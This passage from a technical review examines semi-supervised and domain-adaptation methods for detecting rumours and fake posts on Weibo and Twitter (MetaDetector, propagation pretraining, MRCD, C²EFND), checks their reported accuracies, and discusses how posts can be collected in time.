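2. A detector predicts from these numbers whether the post is fake, and learns from the old event's labels.
3. An event discriminator predicts from the same numbers which event the post is about. This needs no fact-checking, because the researchers know which event each post came from.
4. Training improves the discriminator's guesses, but it also adjusts the convolutional network to make those guesses worse.

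The convolutional network therefore minimises

L = L_label − λ L_event

where L_label is the detector's loss, L_event is the discriminator's loss, and λ is 1 in the experiments. If the discriminator is 90% sure that an old post is old, its loss on that post is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If it can only guess, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The network gains by removing whatever gave the event away. "Spray" would lose influence because it appears only in the new posts, while "nobody is reporting it" could keep its influence if people also wrote it about earlier vaccine scares.

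MetaDetector also gives less weight to old posts that are unlike the new ones. A second discriminator estimates the probability that a post is old from its features, and the weight is 1 minus that probability. If a feature is three times as common in the old posts as in the new ones, an old post with that feature gets a weight of 0.25. When the new event was COVID-19, old posts about viruses generally got higher weights than old posts about diet.

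Ding and colleagues tested six pairings of old and new events on Weibo and six on PHEME. The averages below come from the scores for each pairing. The last row comes from the class counts and assumes that the test samples kept the same proportions.

| Method | Unlabelled posts from the new event | Weibo | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | No | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| EANN-text (alignment without weights) | Yes | 71.6% | 69.1% |
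| ADDA-grl (a network for each event) | Yes | 73.8% | 70.9% |
| MetaDetector | Yes | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Always choosing the event's more common label | No | 67.9% | 70.1% |

MetaDetector beat the ordinary convolutional network on all 12 pairings, which is fair evidence that unlabelled posts about the new event helped. But on four of the six PHEME pairings, MetaDetector was less accurate than a program that called every tweet genuine. As in Dong and colleagues' work, the "fake" class on PHEME appears to contain rumours of every kind, since its 284 Ferguson posts match the number of Ferguson conversations about rumours.

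The weights explain less of the improvement than Ding and colleagues suggest. MetaDetector switches them off when the distance between two events is below 0.8, and every distance between the PHEME events was below 0.64. Without weights, it should be the same as EANN-text, yet it scored 3.1 points higher there on average. Over all 12 pairings, its lead over EANN-text averaged 4.2 points with the weights on and 2.6 with them off. Ding and colleagues report one score per pairing, so chance in training could account for part of both figures.

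### Why alignment can transfer errors

EANN-text did worse than the ordinary network on five pairings, and by more than two points on two of them. Ding and colleagues call this negative transfer. Alignment matches the overall distribution of the posts, P(x), but does not ensure that fake posts are matched with fake posts and genuine posts with genuine ones.

This gets worse when the events have different proportions of fake posts. In one of the Weibo events, 75% of the posts were fake, and in another 34%. Perfect alignment would give the two sets of posts the same distribution of features, so a detector would label the same share of each set fake. A detector that was perfect on the first event would then label 75% of posts about the second as fake, when only 34% were, so at least 41% of its labels there would be wrong.

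On that pairing, EANN-text scored 65.2% and the ordinary network 69.7%. But in the reverse direction, where the proportions differ just as much, alignment raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.2%. Complete alignment would have limited accuracy to 59%, so the alignment must have been partial. Differing proportions are one of several risks, and without labels nobody knows what share of the posts about a new event are false.

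Ding and colleagues also trained on older Weibo events and tested on COVID-19 posts, 16% of which were fake. In one of these tests, MetaDetector caught 13.6% of the fake posts, and its accuracy was 84.0%, about the same as labelling every post genuine. ADDA-grl's result is not comparable, because its scores imply that about 44% of the posts in its test set were fake, while MetaDetector's imply 17%. ADDA-grl appears to have caught 87.6% of the fake posts.

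There is also a practical problem, because the researchers used between 150 and 500 labelled posts from the new event as validation data. A team working on the flu spray at 10:00 on Monday would have no such posts, so it could not check whether alignment was helping.

### Learning from replies

Alignment uses only the wording of the posts, but replies also show how other people reacted. In *Enhancing Rumor Detection Methods with Propagation Structure Infused Language Model*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that replies to rumours tend to take stronger stances and show more emotion than replies to other posts. They designed a form of continued pretraining that teaches a language model which posts in a conversation belong together.

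Suppose A is the original flu spray post. B is a reply to A that reads "Source?", C is a reply to B that reads "My pharmacist says it's nonsense", and D is a reply to A that reads "I knew it". The model receives pairs of posts and predicts three relations.

| Pair | One is the original post | Same thread | Direct reply | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |
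| B and C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| C and D | No | No | No | 0 |

The answers come from the structure of the conversation, so no one has to label anything. In the published formulas, all three predictions use the same score, σ(h_i · h_j), where h_i and h_j are the vectors for the two posts and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The answers for A and C include both 1 and 0, and one score cannot match both, so with equal weights the best compromise is two-thirds, as the last column shows. In effect, the model learns how closely two posts are connected.

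The model first learned to predict hidden words in 2.8 billion English tweets from 2015 to 2022. It then continued with that task and also learned the reply relations, using about 200,000 unlabelled Twitter conversations containing 17 million posts. The researchers then fed the model's vectors into BiGCN, a rumour detector that analyses the tree of replies. The last row below uses word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed set of numbers.

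| Source of the text vectors | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| Conversations only | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| 2.8 billion tweets only | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| word2vec | 84.4% | 88.0% |

This is directly relevant to the claim made for Cross-SEAN. The vectors learned by predicting words in 2.8 billion tweets beat word2vec on one collection and did worse on the other, even though that training should teach a model a great deal about how people write tweets. The second stage, which added the conversations, raised accuracy by 1.6 and 1.9 points. It also included some word prediction, but on less than a hundredth as many tweets, so most of its benefit probably came from the replies.

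The reply task raised scores by between 1 and nearly 4 points across several language models and detectors. Adding it to an existing model took one day on one processor, whereas training the new model from scratch took 14 days on eight high-end processors. Cui and colleagues report that the gains shrank as the number of labelled Twitter15 conversations rose from 10 to 140.

### Results with ten labels

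Cui and Jia, whose ablation with general Weibo posts gave gains of one to two points, also tested very small labelled sets. One of their methods, InfoGraph, learns to recognise which posts belong to which conversation. It computes a vector for each post and one for the conversation as a whole, and a scoring function T rates how well they match. For a matching pair and a mismatched pair, the loss is

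ln(1 + e^(−T_match)) + ln(1 + e^(T_mismatch))

If T does not distinguish the matching pair from the mismatched one and scores both 0, the loss is 1.39. If it scores the matching pair 2 and the mismatched pair −1, the loss falls to 0.44.

After pretraining on the unlabelled conversations, InfoGraph reached 80.8% accuracy on Weibo with only ten labelled ones, where guessing would get 50%. This is the strongest result with few labels in any of these studies. But the Weibo conversations average about 800 posts each, so the ten examples contained thousands of reactions, many of which may have come after people knew the truth. The flu spray post would have far fewer replies in its first hour.

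When all the labels were available, the advantage disappeared. RAGCL, a detector that uses no unlabelled pool, had the highest accuracy on three of the four collections and was 0.1 points behind InfoGraph on the fourth.

The pool was also newer than most of the rumours in the tests, so it came from the right platform but not the right events. Cui and Jia argue that unlabelled posts help more when they were written closer in time to the labelled ones. Their results slightly support this, as the pool added an average of 1.5 points on the newer DRWeibo collection and 1.2 points on the older Weibo one.

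A detector could also use test-time training, which means running such a pretraining task on conversations about the flu spray itself just before classifying them. This assigns no pseudo-labels, so it cannot reinforce wrong ones as self-training does. It relies on the assumption that a model that gets better at matching replies to posts also gets better at recognising rumours. Both studies finished pretraining before giving the model any test rumours, and Cui and colleagues note that their method still needs testing on tasks that require timely updates.

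Later work has used the same pools of posts. *Avoiding Over-smoothing in Social Media Rumor Detection with Pre-trained Propagation Tree Transformer* (2026) pretrains a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, to match source posts with their replies before fine-tuning it on labelled rumours.

### Treating every unlabelled post as genuine

Cui and Jia (2025), in *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection*, use the same pools and simply count every unlabelled post as a non-rumour. Their reasons are that platforms delete many rumours, that popular posts often come from accounts with many followers, which Cui and Jia consider fairly credible, and that most popular posts are about subjects that seldom produce rumours. In the Weibo pool, 82% of posts were entertainment, a category that includes sport and personal life, whereas 67% of the rumours in the labelled Weibo collection were news.

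AD-GSCL trains a network to place rumours close to one another and far from the unlabelled posts. It does not pull the unlabelled posts together, because they cover so many subjects. Adding the unlabelled posts raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% on Weibo and from 89.8% to 91.1% on DRWeibo. Another loss, which trains the model to represent the unlabelled conversations better, added about one more point on each dataset.

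The model could learn to separate news from entertainment instead of rumours from non-rumours, and this would raise its score on one of the study's tests. To imitate a real platform, where rumours are rare, Cui and Jia added 3% of the Weibo pool to the test sets and labelled all of those posts as non-rumours. On DRWeibo, AD-GSCL led the next best model by 8.6 points in AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random rumour above a random non-rumour. On PHEME, which received no extra posts, it led by 0.6 points in AUC but 3.2 points in macro-F1.

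The shortcut would fail on a pool of posts about the flu spray. All of those posts are about news, and many repeat the rumour. Counting them as non-rumours would train the detector to miss the posts it is supposed to catch.

### When two labellers agree

Self-training uses the new posts more directly, by giving them pseudo-labels, but a single model tends to repeat its own mistakes. A second labeller can catch some of those mistakes. For example, a system might combine a small classifier that is right about 75% of the time with a language model that is right about 70% of the time, and train only on posts where they agree.

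If two labellers are right on 75% and 70% of posts and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of posts and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. They therefore agree on 60% of posts, and 52.5/60 = 87.5% of the agreed labels are right.

Errors are seldom independent, though. Both models might take an alarmed tone as a sign of falsehood and misjudge the same exasperated pharmacist. If e is the share of posts that both get wrong, and a and b are the two accuracies, then

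accuracy of agreed labels = (a + b − 1 + e) / (a + b − 1 + 2e)

| Posts both get wrong | Posts they agree on | Agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (independent errors) | 60% | 87.5% |
| 15% | 75% | 80% |
| 25% (the most possible) | 95% | 73.7% |

In the last row, the agreed labels are slightly worse than the small classifier's own. Agreement rises as the labels get worse, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate. To find out which row applies, someone has to check a sample of the agreed labels against the facts.

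### MRCD: a large and a small model

*Collaborative Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called MRCD. Its small model is usually RoBERTa, trained on labelled posts about past events. The large model is Llama 2, Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

1. For each new post, the system searches Bing's news service and a stored collection of articles, and keeps the four texts that share the most informative words with the post.
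2. It gives these texts random labels and shows them to the language model as examples, together with Wikipedia entries on the people, places and organisations that the post mentions.
3. Both models label the post. If they agree and the small model's confidence is at least 0.8, the post joins a "clean" pool. All other posts go into a "noisy" one.
4. The small model trains on the clean pool, and the language model gets its new examples from there.
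5. Both models label the noisy posts again. After three rounds, the small model decides whatever is left.

Step 2 uses random labels because earlier research had found that examples help a language model mainly by showing it relevant text and the form of the answer, even if their labels are wrong. In a test with Llama 3, accuracy was 60.4% with randomly labelled examples from recent news and 58.4% with correctly labelled posts from past events. The difference is only about 29 posts out of 1,426, but the result suggests that unlabelled text on the same subject as the new posts can be as useful in a prompt as labelled text on other subjects.

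The researchers tested MRCD on PHEME's 469 Germanwings conversations and on a collection they call Twitter16. This collection contains tweets about events such as Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon bombing, and is different from the Twitter16 used in the earlier experiments.

| Method | PHEME | Tweets about Sandy and other events |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 71.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3, no examples | 53.5% | 56.2% |
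| Llama 3, four labelled examples | 54.9% | 62.2% |
| MRCD after one round of self-training | 71.7% | 67.8% |
| MRCD after three rounds | 78.8% | 77.2% |

Most of the gain came from repeated self-training on the new posts. Removing the Wikipedia entries lowered performance by only one or two points. Removing the retrieved examples lowered it by 2.6 points on PHEME and 9.2 on the other collection.

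MRCD adapts to the test posts themselves, which is legitimate if the aim is to classify posts that have already appeared. But the experiment did not compare it with ordinary self-training, in which a small model trains itself on the same posts without the language model. The results therefore do not show how much the language model contributed as a second labeller.

### How good the agreed labels were

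Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy of the clean pool in each round for RoBERTa and Llama 3 on the 1,426 tweets, so the agreement calculation can be compared with real data.

| Round | Posts in the clean pool | Clean labels that are right | Small model's accuracy on all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 637 | 75.8% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 728 | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 763 | 87.9% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 798 | 75.8% | 74.3% |
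| 5 | 813 | 74.2% | 71.1% |

In the first round, the small model was right on 64.4% of posts and the language model, Llama 3, on 60.4%. If their errors were independent, 73% of the labels they agreed on would be right. The actual figure was 75.8%, only slightly higher, although the confidence threshold should have raised it further. The comparison is rough because two of the study's tables imply different accuracies for Llama 3. Even in this favourable case, about 154 of the 637 labels used for training were wrong.

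The later figures do not fit the published procedure. Posts that enter the clean pool are supposed to stay there with their labels. Even if all 91 posts added in round 2 were labelled correctly, the pool's accuracy could have risen only to 78.8%, not the reported 87.0%. In round 4, the reported accuracy fell from 87.9% to 75.8%, but even if all 35 added posts were labelled wrongly, it would have fallen only to 84%. Either the models relabelled posts that were already in the pool, or some of the figures are wrong.

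Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline after round 3 to wrong labels accumulating in the pool. Their main result is the score from the best round, but a team without labels for the new event would not know when to stop. The gain over RoBERTa was 3.4 points after two rounds, 12.8 after three and 6.7 after five.

### Sending doubtful posts to people

C²EFND, the later system in *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two labellers and adds human labellers. It handles events in sequence and is designed to retain what it learned from earlier ones.

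When a new event begins, the system selects the 10% of its posts that differ most from the labelled posts it already has, and people label them. These labels train the small model, and they also update the large one, Llama 3, through a small extra set of weights for each event. The two models then label the remaining posts. Posts on which they confidently agree become training data, as in MRCD, and people label another 5%, the posts about which the small model is least certain. After the event, the system discards the pseudo-labels and keeps up to 400 human-labelled posts for later training.

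This division of labour is sensible because the models would learn little from a person confirming a label on which they already confidently agree. But the system never sends such posts to a person for checking, so when both models make the same error, as in the agreement calculation, it can go uncorrected.

Zhou and colleagues compared C²EFND with ARG, a classifier that uses a language model's written reasoning but learns only from labelled posts.

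| Share of posts labelled | ARG, tweets | C²EFND, tweets | ARG, PHEME | C²EFND, PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 81.5% | 74.0% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 83.8% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| 15% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 87.4% | 88.2% | 83.2% | 82.5% |

The advantage is largest with the fewest labels, and on PHEME it disappears with 20% labelled. Nigam and colleagues found the same pattern with newsgroup messages in 2000. But C²EFND also chose which posts to label and updated its language model, and none of the reported ablations removes the pseudo-labelled posts alone. On PHEME after the last event, choosing the posts to label at random lowered the score by 1.7 points, and leaving out the language model updates lowered it by 2.6.

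On tweets about Hurricane Sandy, the small model's accuracy rose from 80.2% in round 1 to 88.1% in round 3, then fell to 86.1% by round 5. Human labels were also added between rounds, so the rise does not isolate the effect of the unlabelled tweets.

This system would need about 1,500 human labels for a pool of 10,000 posts about the flu spray. No one could supply them on Monday morning, because the facts would still be unknown. People could start labelling after Wednesday's fact-check, and the unlabelled posts could then reduce the number of labels needed.

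### What the language models already knew

Both systems used language models trained years after the test events. Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012 and the Germanwings crash was in 2015, so Llama 3's training data probably included many later accounts of both. MRCD also searched current Wikipedia and the web, where the outcome of each story had been available for years. Neither study limited the search to what was online when the tweets appeared. Wikipedia would have nothing to add about the flu spray at 10:00.

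The language models did badly without training, partly because of how the posts were labelled. Llama 3 scored 53.5% on PHEME in the MRCD study and 44.2% in the later one. In both studies, the number of "fake" posts matches the total number of rumours in PHEME, which suggests that true and unverified rumours were labelled fake too. MRCD prompted the model to say whether a post was "more real or more fake", so a model that correctly recognised a true rumour would be marked wrong. RoBERTa had learned from thousands of examples what the label meant in this collection.

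The low scores are therefore poor evidence that language models cannot judge new claims. The models are also old by 2026 standards. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the Llama 3 version had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Even in the older tests, results varied with the model and the task. In Verhoeven and colleagues' experiment with news articles, a DeepSeek reasoning model did better than a fine-tuned classifier. Fu and colleagues' 2026 system, which searches the web before it drafts a note, does much more than the prompts in these experiments.

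Llama 3 with simple prompting and retrieval did not match self-training. In the first round of MRCD, the language model reached 60.4% with retrieved examples and Wikipedia entries, while the small model reached 77.2% after three rounds. In the C²EFND study, Llama 3 was given eight retrieved examples with human labels and reached 67.2% on the tweets and 65.9% on PHEME, still well below the trained classifier.

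These results do not settle the question for current models. A fair test would use an event that happened after the model was trained, restrict the model's searches to pages that existed when each post appeared, and label posts by whether their claims were true. It would compare a model that only searches and answers with one whose answers are also used to train a smaller classifier on the unlabelled posts. If searching alone did as well, the smaller classifier might still be worth training because it could check millions of posts at a lower cost.

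### Getting hold of the posts

All these methods work only if someone can collect the posts in time. This became harder in 2023, when Twitter ended the free API access that researchers had long used to collect tweets. Since then, a team that wants a large pool of posts from X has generally had to pay for the data, obtain special access or scrape web pages.

The existing pools predate most of this change. Cui and colleagues took their 2.8 billion tweets from a public archive, using the years 2015 to 2022. The Twitter conversations date from October 2022 to April 2023. To collect them, Cui and Jia created new accounts, followed random users with large audiences, and ran a program that saved posts and replies from the home page.

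A pool collected this way is biased towards prominent accounts. Cui and Jia regard this as an advantage, since they wanted posts that were probably not rumours. For the flu spray, it would be a serious gap, because the first post might come from an account with 30 followers, and the pool would include the story only after a popular account had picked it up. A keyword search would find the original post sooner, but it would miss posts that said "nasal vaccine" instead of "flu spray".

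Posts may also be deleted before a team can collect them. Cui and Jia checked the 500 most recent user-reported rumours on Weibo's rumour-refuting site between July 2023 and April 2024, and found that only 84 of the original posts were still online. A team that starts collecting after the fact-check may find plenty of corrections but few of the false posts they correct. For the pool to be useful for training, the team has to save posts while the rumour is spreading, before anyone knows which ones are false.
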